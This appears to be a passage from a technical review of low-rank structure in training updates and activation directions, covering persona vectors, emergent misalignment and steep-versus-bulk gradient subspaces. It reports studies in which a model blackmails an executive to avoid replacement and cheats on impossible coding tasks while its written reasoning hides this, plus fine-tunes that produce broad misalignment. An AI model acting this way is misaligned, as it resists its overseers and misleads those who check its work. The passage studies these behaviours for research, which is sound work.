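*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter 95% count to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. These models start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Small components, called Timestep Modules in the paper, signal which refinement step the network has reached. Reinforcement learning changed these modules along 6 to 30 directions, compared with 250 to 650 for training that imitates demonstrations.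 Changes to the rest of the network remained high-rank.

Oh and colleagues restored parts of the trained models to their original weights to see where the improvement came from. On one set of manipulation tasks, reinforcement learning had raised the success rate of the model π0.5 from 42.2% to 89.1%. Keeping only the changes to the Timestep Modules gave a success rate of 87.5%, while keeping only the other changes gave 49.4%. Keeping only the four leading directions in each update preserved most of the performance. In a second robot model, GR00T N1.5, both sets of changes together raised the success rate from 54.4% to 90.3%, but neither set alone raised it above 62%.

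The updates were low-rank because the modules received few distinct inputs, not because of reinforcement learning itself. During reinforcement learning, the modules receive only the few refinement steps that the robot uses, whereas ordinary imitation training draws steps from a continuous range. A matrix that receives only K distinct inputs has a gradient of rank at most K, regardless of the training objective. When Oh and colleagues ran imitation training on the same few steps, its updates were low-rank too.

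Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested what the leading component of such an update learns in language models. Every ten training steps, they replaced the accumulated change in each matrix with its strongest rank-one part, scaled up to the size of the original change. Rewards on the training problems were clearly lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but accuracy on test problems was nearly as good. They infer that the leading component accounts for the gain in reasoning and that much of the rest fits the training set.

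The rest of the update was still useful, though. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues extracted the rank-one part once, after training had finished. For a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B, the score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, and most of the other models also got worse at safety, general knowledge and following instructions. They conclude that the smaller components preserve these abilities. But the leading component had also been enlarged, and this may itself do harm that the smaller ones normally offset, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting model, scored 78.3% on safety with no update at all.

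Most of the energy in the weight change lies in the long tail of components, and the leading component is too small to have much effect unless it is enlarged. A model of training that kept only the leading component might track mathematical skill well but miss a shift in safety.

### From few coordinates to few variables

The few-modes view has its firmest ground in training that takes place inside a slice. Gradient descent on the trainable numbers z follows

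z(t+1) = z(t) − ηPᵀ∇L(w₀ + Pz(t)).

Everything on the right-hand side except z is frozen or set from outside, so the equation is closed by construction. With 13 trainable numbers, the Hessian within the slice has 169 entries, and a researcher could compute all its eigenvalues and watch for one reaching its threshold. An optimizer with memory, such as Adam, adds a few variables per trainable number, and random sampling adds noise, but the system remains small. If its long-run behavior changes abruptly as someone varies a control parameter, the change involves a few dozen variables at most. Near a typical threshold, the center manifold theorem would reduce these to one or two.

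Ordinary training can also move billions of other weights, including along the nearly flat directions of the bulk. The argument extends to ordinary training only if those weights either change in step with the important few or don't affect the behavior in question. Proponents take aligned gradients and low-rank updates as signs that this condition holds, although predicting later updates from early ones would be a more demanding test. They infer that if 13 coordinates are enough to give a model a new behavior, the sudden appearance of that behavior should not need more.

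## The case from behavior: internal directions that track and change conduct

The second line of evidence for the few-modes view comes from a model's activations. A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and updates the list from layer to layer. Researchers can measure and change a trait, such as flattery or malice, along a behavior direction in the space of these lists. If a few modes govern training, such a direction is an obvious candidate for the variable x in a normal form.

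### Finding a direction and testing it

The usual method is the difference of means. Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They average the activations within each set and subtract:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

Averaging cancels much of the random variation between responses, such as their subject, so v mostly reflects the consistent differences between the two sets. Those differences can include more than the trait, so if the malicious responses are also shorter, v will partly measure length.

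Researchers measure the trait in a new response by computing h·u, where h is the response's activation and u is v scaled to length 1. This measurement can show only that the direction correlates with the trait, so they also run two causal tests. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model writes, h → h + αv, which should strengthen the trait. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v, h → h − (h·u)u, which should weaken the trait.

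Suppose a layer's activation has only three numbers. Two malicious responses have activations (5, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 4), and two harmless ones have (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The averages are (4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and their difference is v = (2, 1, 2). v has length 3, so u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The average reading is 5.33 for the malicious responses and 2.33 for the harmless ones. A new response with activation (3, 1, 1) has a reading of 3, which is closer to the harmless average. The two tests change it as follows.

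| | Activation | Reading along u |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1, 1) | 3 |
| After adding v | (5, 2, 3) | 6 |
| After removing the part along v | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |

Removal takes the reading to 0, well below the 2.33 normal for harmless responses, so it can put a model in a state it never reaches by itself. Adding v also changes the reading for any other trait whose direction isn't perpendicular to v. Careful researchers therefore repeat the test with random vectors and check that the model still writes coherently.

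### Persona vectors and the assistant's main axis

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues automated this method and called the results persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. To find the vector for malice, they compared a model's activations under instructions to be evil with its activations under instructions to be kind. An engineer can use such a vector to monitor a trait, suppress it, or detect that fine-tuning has shifted it. Interventions along a single direction have also changed whether models refuse harmful requests.

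In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from single traits to whole characters. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role they generated 1,200 responses and averaged the activations of those that fit the role. They looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. The leading direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the models' default assistant character was close to the consultant end. The roles' scores on this direction correlated above 0.92 across the three models.

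The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role and then sent a harmful request. The further a model had moved from the assistant end during the role-play, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon. Position on the axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but not which character it has adopted.

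Lu and colleagues also used the axis to restrain models. Their method, activation capping, raises an activation's reading to a floor τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. This avoids setting the reading to an unnatural zero, as removing the direction does. Without capping, prompts meant to draw the models into a harmful role succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. In the two larger models, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

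Directions of this kind also exist in a large commercial model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) extracted a vector for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, using stories the model wrote about characters who feel them. In one test, an early version of the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. In those cases, the activations contained information about the model's conduct that a reader of its text would have missed.

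### A shared direction behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the behavior of most interest here. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on bad medical advice. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.8% of the time, according to a judge model that counted only coherent answers. At each of the model's 48 layers, the researchers computed the difference between its average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting vector from a single middle layer to the original chat model's activations caused it to give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

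The removal test used a lighter fine-tune on the same medical data, which modified only nine layers and gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Removing each layer's own vector reduced this to 0%, and removing a single vector instead reduced it to 1%. Removing a vector taken from this medical model also cut misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model fine-tuned far more extensively on reckless advice about extreme sports. This suggests that separate fine-tunes converge on a common representation, perhaps one that the chat model already had.

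*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that misaligned models also share some internal components. It compares three misaligned fine-tunes of a model with 3 billion weights and ranks their attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how much they contribute to the misalignment direction. The same heads held three of the top five positions in every fine-tune.

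Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar by another method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. To see what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a learned dictionary of 2.1 million. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 that had risen most. They selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

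The most powerful of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, activates on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would plausibly give such answers.

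The feature's activation also provided an early warning of misalignment. It rose substantially in models fine-tuned on data with only 5% wrong answers, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment became measurable at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture of right and wrong answers produced a separate model, so this comparison doesn't show the order in which changes occur within one training run.

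Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of open-ended test prompts. When the largest model was steered with one feature, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", 62% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers chose the candidate features mainly by what they appeared to represent, and only a fifth of them produced misalignment. Still, the effect is specific to certain directions. In the three smaller models, the candidates' best misalignment rates averaged 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most.

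Some of the shift is predictable before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. But this figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so a forecast for a single prompt would be less reliable.

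### Where a single direction falls short

The same paper gives the clearest evidence against a universal misalignment direction. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted directions from models fine-tuned on different data and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table shows the similarities for Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over layers.

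| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

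The directions are similar when the training datasets share a conversational format and differ when one dataset consists of code. The transfer between medical and sports advice in Qwen2.5-14B may therefore be partly due to the similarity of the two datasets.

Removing a direction can even increase misalignment. The Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so removing the insecure-code direction leaves the medical-advice direction almost intact. The increase probably came from removing something else along the insecure-code direction, perhaps a component that had been suppressing misaligned answers.

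Misalignment is also a mixture of behaviors, and different directions produce different parts of it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of misbehavior as any fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with its three strongest features and got megalomania, rigid views on gender and calls for mass mobilization in answer to the same prompt. In two of their models, the feature that most effectively caused misalignment did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned versions.

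A single misalignment score can hide differences between types of risk. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B. On average, the Qwen versions became riskier on disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, but both families became safer on copyright.

Even for one dataset, a vector at one layer may reproduce only part of what fine-tuning does. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code one layer at a time, and for some layers this was enough to cause emergent misalignment. They then added the average shift in that layer's activations to the original model. This vector produced similar misaligned answers, but to match the fine-tuned model's rate of misalignment, they had to scale it up so much that the text became less coherent. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned layer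 responds differently to each token, while a steering vector adds the same shift to every token.

Researchers caused emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with a single rank-one adapter, which adds a fixed vector to the activations in amounts that vary by token. That vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer, although adding either one makes the model misaligned. The changes that the two vectors caused later in the network were more alike, with a cosine of 0.42. Different starting directions can therefore lead to partly the same behavior, so steering a model with a direction doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning used that direction.

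Steering a model further along one direction can also produce a different kind of behavior. In Anthropic's blackmail test, moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but stronger steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A predictive model that assumed blackmail always increases with anger would have been wrong at high steering strengths.

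*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests that the emotion vectors may be proxies for the model's representation of its situation, capturing only the part that happens to line up with human emotions. Steering with such proxies would still work to some extent, so successful steering doesn't show what the vectors represent.

### How many dimensions the activations have

The activations as a whole vary along many dimensions. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated how many in 28 open models that use 768 to 4,096 numbers per token. They recorded the activation at the last token of each multiple-choice question, just before the model answered, and treated each question's activation as a point in space.

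One of their estimators calculates the dimension d from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbors. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2ᵈ, which is half the time on a line and about once in 1,000 cases in ten dimensions. Most estimates fell between 5 and 37. For the updates that layers add to the running activation, the estimates typically rose toward the middle of the network and then declined. Joshi and colleagues caution that such estimators are noisy.

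The estimated dimension of activations differs from the intrinsic dimension of a task, which counts trainable coordinates. It is also a local measure. Points along a coiled wire have dimension 1, but one straight direction can't describe the coil. Similarly, activations with an estimated dimension of 37 may need far more than 37 behavior directions. But much of the variation between questions concerns their content, which a model of malice or flattery could ignore.

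The number of directions needed to describe character alone is lower, but still above one. In the role-playing experiment, Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation between roles. Together, all the directions they found accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted vectors for eight styles of reasoning and found that they had an effective rank of 1.85 to 3.74, depending on the model.

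Fine-tuning may also change how the characters are arranged, as well as moving the model from one to another. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, recorded how Qwen3-235B represented 1,000 role descriptions before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. At the last layer, the effective number of directions along which these representations varied fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. Shifting every role equally toward malice would not have changed this number. The result is tentative because the difference between the two conditions averaged only half a percentage point across all layers, and each condition had a single training run. If it holds up, a model's position along one axis leaves out part of the change.

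### The reply: few, even if more than one

Defenders of the few-modes view can accept most of these results. Ten features out of 2.1 million is still a drastic reduction, and a model with five variables would be useful. A trait's overall strength can also be a single number even if the trait spans several layers. Lu and colleagues had to cap 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 at once, but they used one vector per layer and one rule. If the right direction depends on the training data, researchers can extract it separately for each kind of data, just as engineers recompute the critical mode for each new wing.

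*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, so the differences in activations could not come from the wording of the responses. For each of four subject areas, including code, the four strongest directions of difference formed a subspace. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, on a scale where random subspaces score 0.0008 and identical ones score 1.

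Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's contribution to the original model in increasing doses produced misalignment rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. So a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning can be both necessary for emergent misalignment to form and sufficient to produce it.

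The intervention also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so it was less precise than it appears from these numbers. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Either much of the behavior no longer depended on the subspace, or removing it at that stage was a weaker intervention. All these results come from one model.

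In another experiment, Nadaf removed the same directions from the gradients of the weight matrices that write to the activations, but left the activations alone. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. Blocking weight updates along a direction therefore doesn't necessarily stop a behavior from developing, even if that direction is decisive for the behavior in the activations.

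For a given model and kind of training data, a few numbers computed from the activations can measure how strongly a trait is present at a given moment, and changing those numbers can change the model's behavior. Whether an equation using only those numbers can describe how they change during training is a separate question.

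## The case against: steep directions that carry little of the learning

Gur-Ari and colleagues found most of the gradient in the steep subspace and inferred that learning may happen there. A simple way to check is to throw away the rest of each training step and see whether the network still learns. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tried this and found that it does not. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on mini-batches.)

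### Keeping only part of each step

Song and colleagues trained three small networks: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Each training step used 50 examples and a small, constant learning rate. They gave the steep subspace one dimension per class, so it had ten dimensions for the image networks and two for the transformer.

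They first trained each network normally and tracked

χ = ‖g_top‖ / ‖g‖,

the share of the gradient's length that lies in the steep subspace. This is the square root of Gur-Ari's measure f. Once a moving average of χ passed 0.95, which corresponds to an f of about 0.90, they changed the update. In one version they kept only the part of each step inside the steep subspace, and in another they kept only the part in the bulk. They recomputed the subspace at every step, so an out-of-date subspace cannot explain the results.

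Under steep-only training, the loss stopped falling, and over a longer run it rose slowly. With f at 0.90, the steep part should have accounted for about 90% of the immediate improvement, making steep-only training nearly as fast as normal training. Bulk-only training lowered the loss as well as the full update did, even though it discarded most of every step. It also moved the weights about as far as normal training did, while steep-only training left them close to where they were at the switch.

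The networks still had plenty to learn at that point, with training accuracy at about 53% for the convolutional network, where guessing gives 10%, and 69% for the transformer, where guessing gives about 50%. Steep-only training also stalled in two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8. It still stalled when Song and colleagues replaced their squared-error loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and when they used momentum or Adam, although those optimizers' ordinary steps are less aligned with the steep subspace.

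### How noise produces the alignment

In the MNIST network, Song and colleagues switched from mini-batches to the whole training set at step 20,000. Almost at once, χ fell from near 1 to near 0. When they switched another run in the opposite direction, χ jumped from near 0 to near 1. The loss curve changed little in either case, and networks trained by the two methods from the same starting point followed nearly the same path through weight space. Larger batches weakened the alignment, and adding random noise to full-batch descent created it. (At larger learning rates, full-batch descent reaches the edge of stability and aligns for a different reason, but steep-only steps fail there too.)

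This is consistent with Gur-Ari and colleagues' method. They computed the gradient over the whole training set, but at points that noisy steps had reached, as Song and colleagues did when they measured χ. The noise had already pushed the weights slightly up the steep sides of a valley, where even an exact gradient points mostly back toward the valley floor.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a loss in two variables:

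L = (1000x² + y²) / 2.

The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so x is the steep direction and y is the bulk. The gradient is (1000x, y). With a learning rate of 0.0001, each full-batch step shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%. After 100 steps from (1, 1), x is about 0.00003 and y is still 0.99. Nearly all of the gradient now lies along y, and χ is close to 0.

The example imitates mini-batches by splitting the loss into two halves, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, whose average is L. Each step follows one of the two, chosen at random. The extra term moves x up or down by 0.01y, and the steep slope shrinks x by 10% per step. These effects balance when x is typically about 0.023y from zero. There, the gradient along x is 23 times as large as the gradient along y, so χ stays near 0.999 however small y becomes.

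At the point (0.01, 0.5), for example, the gradient is (10, 0.5). The x-component is 99.9% as long as the whole gradient, but of the total loss of 0.175, x contributes only 0.05 and y contributes 0.125. The table gives the expected effect of different updates from this point.

| Update | Change in loss from one step | Loss after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| x only, without noise | −0.0095 | 0.125 |
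| x only, with noise | +0.0030 | about 0.19 |
| y only, with noise | −0.000025 | about 0.05 |
| Both, with noise | +0.0030 | approaches 0 |

The first row agrees with the earlier argument from f, since one noise-free step along x lowers the loss 380 times as much as a step along y. But moving along x can lower the loss by only 0.05 in total, and noise-free training would achieve that within a few dozen steps. With noise, the random movement along x adds more loss than the slope removes, so in x-only training the loss settles slightly above its starting value, much as in the real networks. Each step along y lowers the loss very little, but these steps all point the same way and halve y in about 7,000 steps.

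Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, derive the exact condition for any quadratic loss. (Song is one of the coauthors, so this is not an independent check.) Suppose an update uses only the directions in some set S. Let λᵢ be the curvature along direction i, cᵢ the distance from the minimum along it, and κᵢ² the variance of the gradient noise along it. The expected loss falls in one step if and only if the learning rate is below

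2 Σ λᵢ²cᵢ² / Σ (λᵢ³cᵢ² + λᵢκᵢ²),

where both sums run over S. The numerator is twice the squared gradient. In the denominator, the first term accounts for overshooting and the second for noise, which does more damage where the curvature is higher. At (0.01, 0.5) in the two-variable example, the limit is about 0.00008 for steps along x and 0.4 for steps along y. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between the two, so x-steps raise the expected loss and y-steps lower it.

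Deng and colleagues also calculate the long-run alignment under a constant learning rate. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and the learning rate is small, f approaches the sum of the steep curvatures divided by the sum of all the curvatures. That ratio does not indicate where the remaining loss lies, so a high f late in training need not mean that the steep directions are contributing to learning.

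Their analysis treats the loss as quadratic, which real losses are not. Their long-run results also assume that the number of steep directions grows in proportion to the number of weights, which poorly matches a network with ten steep directions and 100,000 weights. The one-step condition does not depend on this growth assumption. They also note that the contrast between steep and bulk steps can reverse once the loss is near its minimum, because bulk steps can then reduce it only slightly.

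### Shrinking the steep steps and enlarging the rest

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* repeats the experiment with four copies of a network, as in distributed training. Each copy takes five steps on its own mini-batches before the weights are averaged. Steep-only training stalled again, while bulk-only training closely tracked the normal run. Between averaging rounds, the copies differed largely along the steep directions, as expected if movement there is mostly noise.

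There is a mathematical reason for noise to concentrate in these directions. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the large eigenvalues of the Hessian come mainly from its Gauss–Newton term. Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *DOME* that this term equals the covariance of the gradients of individual examples if the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities. The loss then curves most in the directions where those gradients vary most. They estimated these directions while training image classifiers and removed them from every step. This removed most of the gradient's length but had little effect on learning.

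Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, scaled the steep and bulk parts of the update separately instead of removing one. In a transformer with 2 million weights, changing the size of the steep part hardly affected how fast the loss fell, though making it larger caused the loss to spike more often. Tripling only the bulk part sped up training considerably, but tripling both parts made training diverge.

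Zhou and colleagues then used this to train faster. When they halved the steep part and quadrupled the bulk part, two image networks needed 50 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that normally took 200. Language models with 72 million and 134 million weights trained about twice as fast as with AdamW, a standard version of Adam. For these larger models, the researchers estimated the steep directions from recent updates, one block of weights at a time, so the results are less direct evidence than the small experiments. One would also expect a speedup in any problem where a few steep directions limit the learning rate, even if those directions carried some of the learning.

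Ordinary optimizers already do something similar. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for each subspace by dividing the distance the weights moved along the gradient's component in that subspace by the size of that component. The table shows average rates over the first 1,000 full-batch steps of training the film-review transformer.

| Optimizer | Steep subspace | Bulk |
|---|---|---|
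| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Momentum adds up steps that point the same way and cancels steps that alternate, so it enlarges slow, steady movement through the bulk and suppresses back-and-forth movement along the steep directions. Across the experiments, training speed rose with the effective learning rate in the bulk. Individual values fluctuated widely from step to step, so their order of magnitude is more informative than the exact figures.

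The critics' direct evidence comes from small networks. The largest one that researchers trained along the steep directions alone was probably VGG11, which has on the order of ten million weights, and most runs used a few thousand examples. But the explanation requires only noise and a large difference in curvature, and large language models probably have both.

### Leading directions that change with the sample

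A more basic doubt for language models is whether the leading gradient directions are well defined. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) examines the assumption behind GaLore, a method that saves memory during training. GaLore keeps only the strongest directions of each weight matrix's gradient (128 in most of Thomas's tests) and recomputes them at regular intervals. Its users have generally assumed that these directions form a subspace that drifts slowly as the model learns.

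Thomas computed the top 128 directions for a fixed copy of the language model Pythia-160M, using two separate mini-batches. The two resulting subspaces differed by 0.73 of the maximum possible distance. During training, the subspace moved by almost the same amount, 0.74 of the maximum, between recomputations, so nearly all of that apparent movement was sampling noise.

Thomas counted how many directions recur by adding up the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Identical subspaces would score 128. Pythia-160M's average score over four weight matrices was about 39. The score fell as models grew, to 21 for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

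Part of this score is due to chance. The shorter side of the matrices in Pythia-160M is 768, and two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would score about 21 (128²/768). If the directions outside the shared core agree only by chance, the core has about 25 dimensions, not 39. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the shorter side is 4,096, so chance adds only about 3, and the same assumption gives a core of about 18 dimensions. The core therefore seems to be smaller than the raw score suggests, but to shrink less with scale.

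The other directions are unstable because there is no spectral gap at the cutoff. The 128th singular value (the strength of the 128th direction) was only about 0.5% larger than the 129th. When two strengths are this close, a tiny disturbance mixes their directions. For example, in a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues 1.005 and 1, an off-diagonal disturbance of 0.005 turns the eigenvectors by about 32 degrees. With eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the same disturbance would turn them by 0.03 degrees.

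Averaging over more data only partly stabilizes the subspace. When Thomas averaged 64 mini-batches on each side of the comparison, the disagreement fell by only about a quarter. If the weaker directions were pure noise, their strength would have fallen to one eighth, but it fell only to about one third. Most of this long tail is therefore real signal, spread over many directions of similar strength. In a single run, Thomas also found that cutting GaLore from 128 directions to 64 made a model with a billion weights worse at predicting text.

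These measurements concern the gradients of single weight matrices, not the Hessian of the whole network, so they don't refute Gur-Ari and colleagues' result. They support part of it, since at most about 20 directions held half of each gradient's squared size, and Thomas identifies these with the small subspace that Gur-Ari and colleagues described. But the tail makes it hard to reduce training to a few variables, because it contains useful signal and has no natural cutoff.

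### Low dimension from a random walk

Many claims of low dimension are based on principal component analysis (PCA). Like Honarvar's method, PCA ranks perpendicular directions, called components, by how much the saved weights move along them. A few components often account for most of the variation. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that this can happen without any low-dimensional structure.

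They considered a walk in which every step is random and independent of the others. When the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k holds a share

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. This concentration arises because every point on the walk includes all the steps before it. Points close in time are close together in space, and the largest difference is between the early points and the late ones. PCA picks this out as the first component. Plotted against each other, the leading components even trace smooth, regular curves, which a researcher could easily mistake for a simple law of motion.

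Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this with two real training runs, one of a linear model on CIFAR-10 and one of ResNet-50, a large image network, on ImageNet. In both, the variance fell off across components much as it does in a random walk with a steady drift. The falling loss shows that training isn't random, but one cannot tell from the share of variance on a few components whether training has a few modes or is a drift plus noise in thousands of dimensions.

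In Honarvar's analysis of Pythia-70M, the leading 20 directions accounted for about 97% of the change in the model's token scores. A random walk would also place about 97% of its variance on its first 20 components. The match may be a coincidence, because the first figure describes output and the second describes movement. Still, such a percentage is weak evidence without a random-walk comparison. Honarvar's blocking experiment is much less vulnerable to this objection, because blocking other directions with similar amounts of movement did far less harm.

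### Replies from the few-modes side

Proponents of the few-modes view can answer that Song and colleagues showed only that the steep directions are the wrong ones to track, which leaves open whether a few others would work. In the two-variable example, x soon settles into small fluctuations around zero, and y then shrinks by 0.01% per step regardless of x. The variable along the flat direction, y, is therefore enough to predict the average course of training. In the real networks, the bulk-only experiment showed that learning can continue outside the steep subspace, but it did not count how many bulk directions the learning used.

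There is some evidence that the number can be small. Song and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tao Li and colleagues trained ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 inside a 15-dimensional subspace with no loss of test accuracy. Li's group found the subspace by applying PCA to weights saved during training. In the two-variable example, the same procedure would choose a direction close to y. The random-walk artifact cannot explain this result, because the network did learn inside the subspace. But the researchers had to observe training first to find the directions, so the result doesn't provide a way to choose the variables in advance.

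Much of the bulk may also contribute little to what a network learns. In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) studied how a small change in a network's starting weights alters its final weights. The training Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and its singular values show how much training stretches or shrinks a small change in each direction. They computed it for a network with 4,810 weights trained to recognize small images of digits. Training magnified changes along roughly 500 directions, shrank them along roughly 750, and preserved them almost exactly along about 3,000. Changes along those 3,000 directions had virtually no effect on the network's answers to ordinary test images.

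The 3,000 directions that Belrose and Scherlis call the "bulk" are different from the bulk of the Hessian. For a quadratic loss under gradient flow, a direction with curvature λ has a singular value of e^(−λt) after training time t, so a singular value of 1 requires essentially zero curvature. In Song and colleagues' example, 20,000 steps correspond to t = 2, and the y-direction has a singular value of e^(−2), about 0.14. It is in the Hessian's bulk but is not one of the idle directions that Belrose and Scherlis describe. The two papers are therefore compatible, because the flat directions of the Hessian can include some that carry the learning and many more that do nothing.

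When Belrose and Scherlis allowed training only along the idle directions, the network could not learn until they included about 4,000 of them. With about 750 of the most magnified directions, or about 1,000 of the most shrunken ones, the final test loss was not much worse than normal. (Elsewhere in the paper they give these numbers as about 1,000 and 300.) These numbers are well below the full 4,810 directions, but far above one or two. Li and colleagues had already shown that networks can learn in random subspaces of modest size, so this reduction is less surprising, and less informative, than the failure along the idle directions.

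Another reply is to choose the directions by a different rule. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* ranks the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the current gradient lies along each one, regardless of its curvature, and keeps just enough to reach a set share of the gradient's squared length. On four standard physical equations, including those for heat and waves, training in this subspace matched full training. To get past the stalling that Song and colleagues found, the method relied on setting that share very close to 100% and using a line search, which tries several step lengths and picks a good one.

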